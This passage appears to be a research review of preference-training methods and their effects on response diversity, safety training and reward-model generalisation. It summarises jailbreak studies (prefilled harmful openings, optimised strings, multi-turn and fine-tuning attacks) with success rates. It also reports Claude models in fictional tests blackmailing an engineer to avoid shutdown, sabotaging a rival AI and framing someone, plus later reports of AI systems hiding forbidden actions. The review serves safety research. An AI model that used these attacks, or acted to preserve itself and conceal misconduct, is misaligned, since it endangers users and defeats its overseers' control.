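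$$D(y_i) = 1 - \max_{j \neq i}\, \mathrm{sim}(y_i, y_j)$$

where sim is the similarity between two responses' embeddings. ReDiPO pairs responses with similar rewards and marks the one with the higher D as chosen. For each prompt it keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gaps in D and trains on them with DPO.

Samuel and colleagues tested three models by counting the different answers in ten responses to NoveltyBench prompts. They also used MT-Bench to test general conversation, IFEval to test how well the models followed explicit instructions, and the HarmBench safety test to measure how often each model carried out harmful requests.

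| Model | Training | Different answers in 10 | MT-Bench | IFEval | Harmful requests carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None added | 2.56 | 7.45 | 81.7% | 4.2% |
| | DivPO | 2.57 | 7.28 | 83.2% | 5.0% |
| | ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.04 | 81.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | None added | 5.57 | 6.92 | 82.3% | 10.4% |
| | DivPO | 5.23 | 7.06 | 82.8% | 9.2% |
| | ReDiPO | 7.43 | 6.96 | 84.3% | 8.3% |
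| Llama-3.1-8B | None added | 5.16 | 6.48 | 74.3% | 22.5% |
| | DivPO | 4.97 | 6.08 | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| | ReDiPO | 7.42 | 6.59 | 68.4% | 19.2% |

ReDiPO raised the number of different answers by 134%, 33% and 44%, while DivPO changed it by 0%, −6% and −4%. On the combat sports prompt, the original Llama model named boxing in eight of ten replies, and so did the DivPO version. The ReDiPO version named boxing in four replies and four other sports in the remaining six. DivPO probably did poorly because it measured diversity here by low probability under the model, so an oddly worded sentence about boxing would count as diverse.

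Prompting did not match the training either. When system prompts asked for unusual answers, the original models gave 3.75, 6.34 and 5.21 different answers, each figure averaged over three prompts.

ReDiPO mostly preserved general quality. The clearest losses were 0.41 points on MT-Bench for Qwen and 6 points on IFEval for Llama. ReDiPO's rate of harmful answers was lower than the original model's in all three cases, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap. The results therefore show no increase in harm but don't establish an improvement in safety. Ordinary DPO on the same prompts raised Llama's rate of harmful answers from 22.5% to 36.7%.

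The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time, using OLMo:

| Version of ReDiPO | Different answers in 10 |
|---|---|
| Original model, no added training | 5.57 |
| Random pairs instead of the most diverse | 5.76 |
| No rewriting of base-model responses | 6.64 |
| No limit on the reward gap within a pair | 7.18 |
| No quality filter | 7.21 |
| Full method | 7.43 |

Almost all the gain disappeared when the pairs were random, even though they came from the same filtered pool. Varied candidates were therefore not enough to produce varied output, and the labels also had to favour variety. Rewriting also helped. Samuel and colleagues credit the quality filter and the reward limit with protecting general quality and safety, but the measured differences are small. For example, the rate of harmful answers was 9.2% without the quality filter and 8.3% with it, while the interval around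 each main result for OLMo is about 3.5 points either way.

All of these versions included some of the base model's responses, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from answers that the post-trained model rarely writes and how much came from a better rule for selecting among its usual answers. Training only on the post-trained model's responses, with the same rule, would settle this.

Training for variety can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. DDPO trains on stories written by people and gives more weight to pairs whose chosen response is unusual. Qwen3-4B trained with DDPO produced 6.83 different answers, compared with 5.88 when trained with ReDiPO on the same story prompts. But the DDPO model complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, against 7.5% for the ReDiPO model and 4.2% for the original model. The cause may be the human-written responses rather than the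 weighting, since DDPO doesn't rewrite or filter them.

### More varied or more robust

A model that gives more varied outputs will not necessarily keep behaving well when the prompt or situation changes. For example, it could suggest ten different names for a horse and still comply with a harmful request disguised as fiction. Samuel and colleagues used only direct harmful requests, so their results do not show how a model responds to disguised ones.

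More variety might make a model's refusals less reliable. If a model complies with a harmful request in 1% of its responses, someone who samples 100 responses has a 63% chance of getting at least one that complies. The HarmBench test would not detect this, because it used only one response to each request, generated by always choosing the most probable next token.

Two of the trials come closer to testing robustness. Sun and colleagues trained four models on general instructions and tested them on MT-Bench, whose questions were not in the training data. The curiosity bonus raised scores by 0.10 to 0.47 points out of 10 compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but MT-Bench also consists of general instructions, so the change of domain is mild.

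The other trial involves agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent to keep several ways of succeeding. They took successful runs in simulated games and an online shop, went back to a point partway through, and had a much larger model try different actions from there. They ran each attempt to the end to see whether that action could still lead to success.

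Their loss, like DPO's, favors successful actions over failed ones, but it does not treat one of two successful actions as the winner. Instead, the target odds between them are the square root of the reference model's odds. If the reference model chooses between them 90% to 10%, the target is 75% to 25%. Averaged over three benchmarks, the trained 1.7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 68% for DPO on the same data. It also found more distinct successful routes, at 0.40 per attempt compared with 0.31. Versions of DivPO adapted to this setting did little better than DPO on either measure.

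To test recovery, Ko and colleagues took each model's successful runs in BabyAI, a navigation game, replaced one action partway through with a different valid action, and let the model continue. The model trained with their method recovered 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.7% for DPO. This is the most direct evidence in this group that training on several good options helps when something goes wrong. But the same model also succeeded more often in the ordinary game (92% against 84%), so greater skill could explain some of the difference in recovery. Comparing models with equal success rates in the ordinary game would show whether the method improves recovery apart from general skill.

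Greater variety is the wrong target for many requests. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models are more varied than the data they should match. *Sample What You Say* (2026) trains models to follow probabilities stated in the prompt and notes that restoring diversity is no substitute for this. For example, a model asked to simulate a coin that lands heads 80% of the time would be more varied, but wrong, if it answered heads half the time. *NoveltyBench* acknowledges that users need consistent answers in medicine and law.

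## Tests of safety training on unfamiliar inputs

Safety training has to work on inputs missing from the training data, because people can phrase a harmful request in countless ways and a model acting as an agent can meet situations its developers never considered. Tests on such inputs support the case for broad coverage more than the case for taking candidate responses from many models.

### Safety in the first few tokens

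Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a response. They gave 330 harmful requests to safety-trained chat models and their base models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the chat version of Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

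These openings alone can prevent most harmful answers. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but the rate fell to 2.1% when the researchers began its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue. For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so a developer can make one look safe by teaching it little more than how to begin a refusal.

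Qi and colleagues then gave each chat model and its base model the same harmful answers and compared their predictions for each token. The KL divergence between the two was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones, so once a harmful answer is under way, the chat model continues it much as the base model would. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never complied with the harmful requests alone, but it complied 42.1% of the time when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time with the first 40.

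Six fine-tuning steps on 100 harmful examples raised the same model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Full training on those examples produced a rate of 88.9% with the ordinary loss, but only 4.6% with a loss that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens.

### Why ordinary data do not cover a bad start

A model assigns a probability to a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. For a harmful answer u with tokens u₁, u₂ and so on,

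$$\pi(u \mid x) = \pi(u_1 \mid x)\;\times\;\pi(u_2, u_3, \ldots \mid x, u_1)$$

If training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer has zero probability, even if the model would always finish it once someone else wrote that token. DPO does not prevent this, because its loss depends only on the probability of the whole response. Halving the probability of the first token improves the loss exactly as much as halving the probability of the fiftieth.

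To prevent this, the training data would have to include responses that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Qi and colleagues explain why such responses are rare. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning have no reason to begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses itself, and once it has learned to refuse immediately, it rarely produces a harmful start that the reward could penalise.

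Suppose a model starts one response in 1,000 badly and recovers from one bad start in 100. A recovery then appears about once in 100,000 samples, so even a group of 64 would almost always miss it. Varying the wording of the candidates would not help, because a set could contain a dozen very different refusals and several harmful answers without any example of a response that starts harmfully and then recovers.

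### Training on recovery examples

Qi and colleagues wrote the missing responses themselves, producing 256 recovery examples that each combine a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and a refusal. During training, half of the draws omitted the harmful text, leaving an ordinary refusal, and the rest included 1 to 100 tokens of it. The refusal can interrupt the harmful answer mid-sentence, so the text is often incoherent. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples and on its own earlier answers to harmless instructions, which preserved its ordinary behaviour.

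| Attack | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supplying 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request, first test set | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adding an optimised string to the request, second test set | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varying the sampling settings, first test set | 54.9% | 11.3% |
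| Varying the sampling settings, second test set | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate on general instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

The improvement against supplied text is the least surprising, since the recovery examples cover exactly that case. The other two attacks are a better test of whether the training carries over to new inputs, but they exploit the same weakness, because both work by getting the model past its usual opening. After this training, optimised strings still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time, and fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo the model's safety training.

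This experiment used no candidate sets or preference pairs. Qi and colleagues mention a link to exploration in reinforcement learning but leave it for later work. Still, the result helps answer whether a few hundred examples can be enough, which the arithmetic of rare behaviours leaves open. A few hundred were enough here when they demonstrated the missing behaviour directly, even though Llama 2's much larger safety training had not closed the gap.

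### A separate objective for refusals

Recovery examples may help less if the loss makes poor use of them. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO does. If y_s is a safe response, y_u is an unsafe one and h is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, the strength of a DPO update is proportional to

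$$\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\,h(y_s) - h(y_u)\,]\big)$$

The pair's weight in the DPO gradient starts at 0.5. With β at 0.5, as in the experiments, making the unsafe response 22,000 times less likely reduces the weight to 0.007, even if the refusal has become no more likely. The pair then has almost no further effect on training. The probability taken from the unsafe response may have gone to a third response, as in likelihood displacement.

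Their method, dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR), trains on the two responses separately. For one example, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi\big(y_s \mid x,\, \text{first } k \text{ tokens of } y_u\big) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\, h(y_u)\big)$$

The first term is supervised fine-tuning on recovery examples, which keeps raising the refusal's probability no matter how unlikely the unsafe response has become. The second term lowers the probability of the unsafe response. A weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more weight on the tokens that matter most for a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them as the tokens to which an already aligned model assigns a much higher probability than the reference model does.

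The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B.

| Training | Supplied start | Optimised string | Conversation over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuning on recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |

Fine-tuning on recovery examples produced most of the improvement against attacks that supply the start of a harmful response, and the dual objective added a few points. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model using DPO with and without these starts. It resisted the attack much better when trained with them, so the examples helped under more than one loss. But after DPO, the model assigned refusals a lower probability following a harmful start than the original model did.

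None of these methods made Llama 3 much more resistant to conversations that lead towards a harmful request over several turns. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the refusal training contained no such conversations, which would be another gap in coverage. W-DOOR helped the smaller Gemma-2-2B more, reducing the success rate of these multi-turn attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%. More data may not be the only remedy, because an earlier method that alters a model's internal representations of harmful content lowered the multi-turn rate for Llama 3 to 21.3%. With that method, attacks that supplied the start of the model's answer still succeeded 33.8% of the time.

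### Pairs from one model or from many

Recovery examples add a behaviour that the data lacked, whereas more generators may add only new ways of writing. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the safest models were trained on pairs they had written entirely themselves.

The researchers tested six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters and already fine-tuned on a mixture of general and safety data. They took 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset, built preference pairs in seven ways and trained each model with DPO. In some versions, a reward model picked the best and worst responses from a pool. In others, the chosen response always came from an outside source and the rejected one from the model being trained.

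The safety test gave each trained model 100 harmful requests. GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. A second measure counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrases. The table averages both measures over the six models.

| Source of the pairs | Success rate, GPT-4o | Success rate, phrase search |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model, ranked by a reward model | 14% | 54% |
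| Eleven models, ranked by a reward model | 22% | 36% |
| The original pairs, labelled by people | 26% | 74% |
| Six models of similar size, ranked by a reward model | 28% | 63% |
| GPT-4o's response always chosen, the model's own rejected | 54% | 77% |
| A larger open model's response always chosen, the model's own rejected | 55% | 85% |
| The dataset's preferred response always chosen, the model's own rejected | 57% | 86% |

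Self-generated pairs gave the lowest rate for all six models, as scored by GPT-4o. Some gaps, such as 27% against 30% for Qwen2-7B, are too small to mean much with 100 requests, but the order was consistent. The researchers found the same pattern with prompts from a second safety dataset.

Under the phrase search, the eleven-model pool was instead best or tied for best with every model. The two measures may disagree because the search would count refusals in unusual wording as compliance. GPT-4o's scores are probably more reliable because it can read the whole answer, but the advantage of self-generated pairs over a large pool depends on those scores being right.

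The test was also less demanding than the term "attack success rate" suggests. The example that Wang and colleagues print is an undisguised harmful request, and the training prompts dealt with similar subjects. The results therefore show which models learned to refuse, but are weaker evidence of whether those models would still refuse a determined attacker.

For comparison, the researchers built pairs from 10,000 general prompts in the same ways and tested the models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. Each model's average score varied by at most two points across these datasets. The paper's tables show no advantage in general performance for multi-model data, although the researchers claim one in the abstract. These benchmarks may be insensitive to preference training, since the source of the candidate responses made a large difference in the AlpacaEval comparisons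 of on-policy and off-policy data.

### Telling the responses apart by surface cues

Wang and colleagues think the models trained on mixed pairs learned to recognise the source of a response instead of what makes it safe, which is the shortcut He and colleagues suspected. When GPT-4o wrote every chosen response, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps. With self-generated pairs, it stayed fairly high and declined slowly.

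To measure how easily chosen and rejected responses could be told apart, they trained a linear classifier on them. On the GPT-4o pairs, it scored nearly every chosen response close to 1 and nearly every rejected response close to 0. The scores for self-generated pairs overlapped. A plot of the classifier's loss against the attack success rate, across all the models and datasets, showed that safety was best when the pairs were moderately separable. Pairs that were very hard to separate also produced worse results, perhaps because the two responses barely differed in safety or the labels contradicted each other.

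The classifier evidence is suggestive, but a classifier may separate responses easily for reasons other than style. For example, it could separate refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly, and that difference would be what the developer wants to teach.

The researchers tried to find the cue but failed. They started from a version with a success rate of 51%. Matching the average length of chosen and rejected responses gave 49%, removing stray formatting gave 60%, and keeping only pairs in which both responses were equally relevant to the prompt gave 53%. A less obvious feature could be responsible. Rewriting both responses in one style before training, as ReDiPO does with base-model responses, would be a stronger test.

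The labels could also explain these results. In the three worst versions, nobody checked whether the outside response was safer, so even a good refusal from the model being trained became the rejected response. When a reward model chose from a pool of eleven models instead, the average success rate fell from about 55% to 22%, four-fifths of the way to the result for self-generated pairs. Wang and colleagues describe a version in which a reward model judges between GPT-4o's responses and the model's own, which would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the mixture. Their full table of safety results does not include it.

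### More generators and better coverage

*More is Less* is good evidence against assuming that candidate responses from more models make the trained model safer, but it does not show that variety itself is harmful. The eleven-model pool gave safer results on average than the six-model pool, so safety did not steadily decline as the number of generators rose. Self-generated pairs may have done better because they were the only ones written entirely on-policy. Training each model on pairs written by one other model would have helped show whether the advantage came from on-policy data or from less variety.

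The experiment is also consistent with coverage being important. Self-generated pairs can teach a model to refuse only if the model sometimes writes a safer response and sometimes a less safe one. These models had already been fine-tuned on safety data, and they evidently wrote enough of both for the reward model to find a useful contrast.

In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, most of the self-generated pairs contained two refusals, and training on them made the models refuse less often. Wang and colleagues started from less thoroughly trained models and used the best and worst of several responses. A single generator seems to be enough when its responses really differ in safety, but risky otherwise.

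### Teaching reasons instead of cases

A model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs because its training data lacked similar prompts. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examines such a failure in the company's Claude 4 models. In fictional tests, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged a competing AI's research or framed someone for a crime. They were acting as agents with access to tools, but nearly all of their safety training was ordinary chat.

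Kutasov and colleagues believe that in situations that safety training didn't cover, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, where many stories depict AIs that behave badly. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. The explanation also fits the theoretical result that responses missing from the preference data cannot be ranked using that data, so their relative probabilities depend largely on the starting model.

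The researchers first tried training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They used a model judge to select about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning worked even less well, apparently because that model misjudged such cases. When the researchers instead prompted the assistant to think carefully about ethics as it wrote the responses, and removed that prompt before training, the rate fell to about 3%. A dataset nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

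Training on 3 million tokens of advice conversations gave the same low rate as training on about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios. In these conversations, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant responds with thoughtful advice, so the assistant has no tools to misuse and no interests of its own at stake. The model trained on them also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, where training on the test-like scenarios had brought no improvement.

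The released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on artificial scenarios like the tests and almost never used blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the artificial scenarios. Other parts of the training also differed between the two models, so this comparison is less controlled.

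Less similar material also helped. Before fine-tuning a model for chat, the researchers trained it on stories in which AIs act well and on generated documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should think and behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other tests. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks.

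These experiments vary the content of training but not the candidate sets. Most of them use single transcripts or documents, with no rejected response or judge's comparison, so they cannot show whether a wider choice of candidates would have had the same effect. The advice data do show how much the response can matter. In the last step of producing them, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. A model trained on the same prompts without this step misbehaved 19% of the time, instead of about 1%.

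In one reinforcement learning experiment, researchers kept the users' messages from existing safety tasks but added tool descriptions and more elaborate system prompts. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model's behaviour in the agentic tests still improved somewhat faster. This suggests that modestly changing the range of prompts can help safety training carry over to a new setting.

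Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why some of the methods work. They ran most of the experiments on two sizes of Claude, and their tests cover a limited number of situations.

### Assessments of newer models

Lindsey (2026), from another Anthropic team, is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Lindsey judges that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The update is an assessment by researchers who study these models, not a controlled experiment, and it does not attribute the failures to narrow candidate sets.

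In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test training methods for ten known problems, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents could measure their progress on public safety benchmarks, which created a risk of fixing only what those benchmarks test. But the best methods also worked on a benchmark held back from the agents, in multi-turn audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they were developed for.

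The two accounts are compatible. Chen and colleagues chose problems that researchers already knew how to measure, whereas a developer may not know about a gap in the training data until a model fails. Anthropic also notes that the study did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

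## Tests of reward models and tuned models in new domains

A narrow set of candidate responses gives no signal about the behaviour missing from it. It can also do harm through the reward model, which is less reliable on responses unlike those in its training pairs. If the reward model scores some unfamiliar kind of response too highly, reinforcement learning makes that kind more common.

### When length stops predicting quality

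In the earlier example about length, suppose the starting model writes answers of 100 and 200 words equally often, plus a 1,000-word answer once in 10,000 samples. Judges prefer the 200-word answers to the 100-word ones 73% of the time because they are more complete, so the reward model learns to give 1 point for every extra 100 words. That rule fits nearly all the pairs, but it scores the 1,000-word answer 8 points above the 200-word one, even if judges would find it padded. With β at 1, the policy that exactly solves the KL-penalised objective writes 1,000-word answers 30% of the time, and with β at 0.5 it almost always does. A test on held-out pairs would probably miss the problem, since only one pair in 5,000 contains such an answer.

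*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimised policy's responses.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why more data may not close the gap. A reward model that cannot represent the judges' preferences exactly fits them best where it has the most data. Unlimited pairs from the starting model would give the best fit for that model's responses, which is generally not the best fit for the current policy's responses.

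Their remedy retrains the reward model on the same pairs but gives each pair the weight

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

A pair counts nine times as much if the policy is now three times as likely as the starting model to write each of its two responses. On a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model, retraining twice in this way raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, averaged over three runs, without new responses or labels.

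Most of the improvement may come from a change other than the correction. Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the previous policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, ordinary PPO scored 59.6%, PPO with only this change scored 67.5%, and the full method scored 68.6% after one retraining and 71.7% after two. They also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to stop a few pairs from dominating, which reduces a weight of 1,000 to 1.007. Weighting also cannot help with a kind of response that is missing from the pairs.

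Another method, from *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's responses during PPO. This sped up training and improved results on a separate test set.

A reward can stay accurate as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared a judge model's rewards with an answer key on 25,600 samples per run while a small Qwen model trained. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy had not learned to inflate it. But questions with checkable answers are a favourable case, and longer training might have changed the policy more.

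### Why DPO's implicit reward depends on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy with the explicit reward from a separate reward model, using the same language models, pairs and loss. The two rewards are

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = u^{\top}e(x,y), \qquad r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

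where e(x, y) is the model's internal representation of the prompt and response together, and u is a list of learned weights.

Suppose training teaches a preference for "Yes" over "No" while the representations stay fixed. The explicit reward of any other answer rises if its representation is more like that of "Yes" than that of "No", so the reward of "Sure" should rise. The implicit reward uses a separate output vector for each word, and the loss depends only on the vectors for "Yes" and "No". Training therefore leaves the vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" unchanged, and their rewards stay equal. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-word responses and fixed representations, the implicit reward ranks unseen words no better than chance. The earlier example with "No" and "Never" simplified in the opposite way, by fixing the word vectors and letting the prompt's representation change.

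The implicit reward can do worse than chance on longer responses. Raising the probability of the chosen wording can make its paraphrases less likely, while lowering the probability of the rejected wording can make its paraphrases more likely. To test this, the researchers wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained four small models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

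In a larger experiment, the researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback or on a set of mathematics pairs. They then measured how often each reward ranked the better response higher.

| Training pairs | Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
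| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit reward was more accurate on reworded UltraFeedback responses, although rewording lowered its accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit reward was more accurate by almost 10 points. Razin and colleagues have no explanation for that advantage. Neither reward learned anything useful about chat and code from training on mathematics alone.

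One rival explanation for the weakness of implicit rewards is that a model trained with DPO has to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this with a puzzle that asks for a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward identified correct routes 99.3% of the time, versus 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the same model never wrote a correct route. A model can therefore rank responses accurately without being able to produce good ones.

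The results suggest that DPO may need candidate sets that express the same preference in several wordings. Training on a dataset with only eight different responses led to almost total failure on paraphrases, while training on UltraFeedback, which contains responses from many models, led to a much smaller drop. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not test the effect of changing only the wording of the training responses.

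### Reward models and differing preferences

A reward model also has to recognise that the best response depends on what the user wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark to test this. For each of 1,097 questions, a pool of seven language models supplied four responses that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Models then wrote a prompt to suit each response, so the best of the same four responses changes with the prompt. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to use in a safety workshop for teenagers.

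The most accurate of the 24 reward models chose correctly between two responses 70.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best model at picking the right response out of four did so 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This model had 235 billion parameters and ranked all four responses at once, but it gave the same ranking for three phrasings of a prompt only 16.3% of the time. A specialised 8-billion-parameter reward model was almost as accurate, at 49.2%, and gave consistent rankings 58.0% of the time.

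The results also include two 8-billion-parameter models from the Tulu 3 project, an explicit reward model and a DPO-trained policy. The explicit reward model chose the correct response from a pair 62.7% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the policy's implicit reward. These results are consistent with the UltraFeedback results on familiar subjects.

*RMGAP* shows that many reward models respond weakly to a stated preference, but it does not show that narrow candidate sets cause this. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, so people may not choose some of the responses intended as matches. Zhou and Li also did not check whether a higher score leads to a better policy.

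None of these reward model studies trains one model on pairs from a single generator and another on the same number of pairs from many generators, then tests both on responses from a generator absent from both training sets. With the same prompts and judge throughout, this comparison would show whether adding generators makes the reward more reliable once the policy starts to change.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on new inputs

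A policy trained with a flawed reward model can still do at least as well as a model that only imitates good answers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared three methods in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. These were supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling, in which the fine-tuned model writes 16 responses and a reward model picks one. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to summarise Reddit posts and also tested them on news articles. They also took models trained on general instructions and tested them on a different instruction set and on requests with several steps.

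In GPT-4's evaluations, reinforcement learning beat supervised fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Performance on unfamiliar inputs dropped about equally for both methods on summaries and on the different instruction set. Reinforcement learning lost much less only on multi-step requests, the largest shift in inputs. The reward model for summaries generalized well, with an accuracy of 75.8% on Reddit posts and 71.6% on news articles, where human annotators also agreed less often.

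The researchers then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Reinforcement learning reduced variety in wording and meaning, but a third measure, based on whether summaries contradicted each other, hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. Best-of-16 sampling did not make them more alike in wording or meaning, so using a reward model does not by itself cause the loss of variety. A stronger KL penalty reduced both performance and variety.

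Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and diversity, but the two effects were clearest on different tasks. The smaller drop in performance appeared with multi-step instructions, while the diversity results come from summarisation. Early tests found no meaningful differences in diversity between the instruction-following models, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs.

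DPO did better than PPO in an early test of the same move from Reddit to news. Rafailov and colleagues found that their DPO model's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO, when the models always chose the most probable next token.

### Synthetic preferences for a new domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested six training methods on three changes of domain: from Reddit summaries to news summaries, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime requests to requests about violence. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable. ORPO combines imitation of the chosen response with a penalty on the rejected one and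 needs no reference model.

The researchers also made synthetic preference pairs for the new domain. In every pair, the chosen response was a larger teacher model's answer to the prompt, and the rejected response was the dataset's original answer. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano preferred the Llama model's summary to the reference summary.

| Training data | Method | Reddit posts | News articles |
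|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| Reddit | DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| Reddit | PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| Reddit | GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| Synthetic news | Supervised fine-tuning only | 95.7% | 83.4% |
| Synthetic news | DPO | 95.8% | 78.5% |
| Synthetic news | GRPO | 87.2% | 80.2% |

In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, but DPO did much better on Reddit, the training domain. DPO's higher Reddit score accounts for almost all of the difference between the two methods' drops in win rate from Reddit to news, which were 32 points for DPO and 4 for GRPO. The researchers conclude from these drops that DPO specialises too much in its training domain, but a large drop does not necessarily mean poor performance in the new domain.

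Synthetic news pairs helped every method in the table. The same teacher also wrote synthetic pairs for Reddit, which tested how much of the gain came from its quality. DPO on those pairs scored 62.9% on news, compared with 58.1% for the original Reddit pairs and 78.5% for the synthetic news pairs. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the new domain. Training on a tenth of the synthetic data was almost as good, at 77.1%.

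The win rates probably exaggerate the improvement. Every synthetic pair trains the model to prefer the teacher's answer to the reference answer, and the win rate then measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. The model could also learn the shortcut that He and colleagues described, because the source of a response always predicts its label.

The summaries became much less varied. On a measure of differences in meaning between summaries of the same text, the fine-tuned Reddit model scored 0.46 and the Reddit DPO model 0.24. DPO on synthetic news pairs scored 0.07 or 0.08, whereas GRPO with synthetic data scored 0.25. About 10% of the summaries from models trained on synthetic pairs followed a template that began with "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and 0.2% of human summaries. A single teacher's habits can thus pass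 directly to the trained model, and a judge that reads one summary at a time will not detect this.

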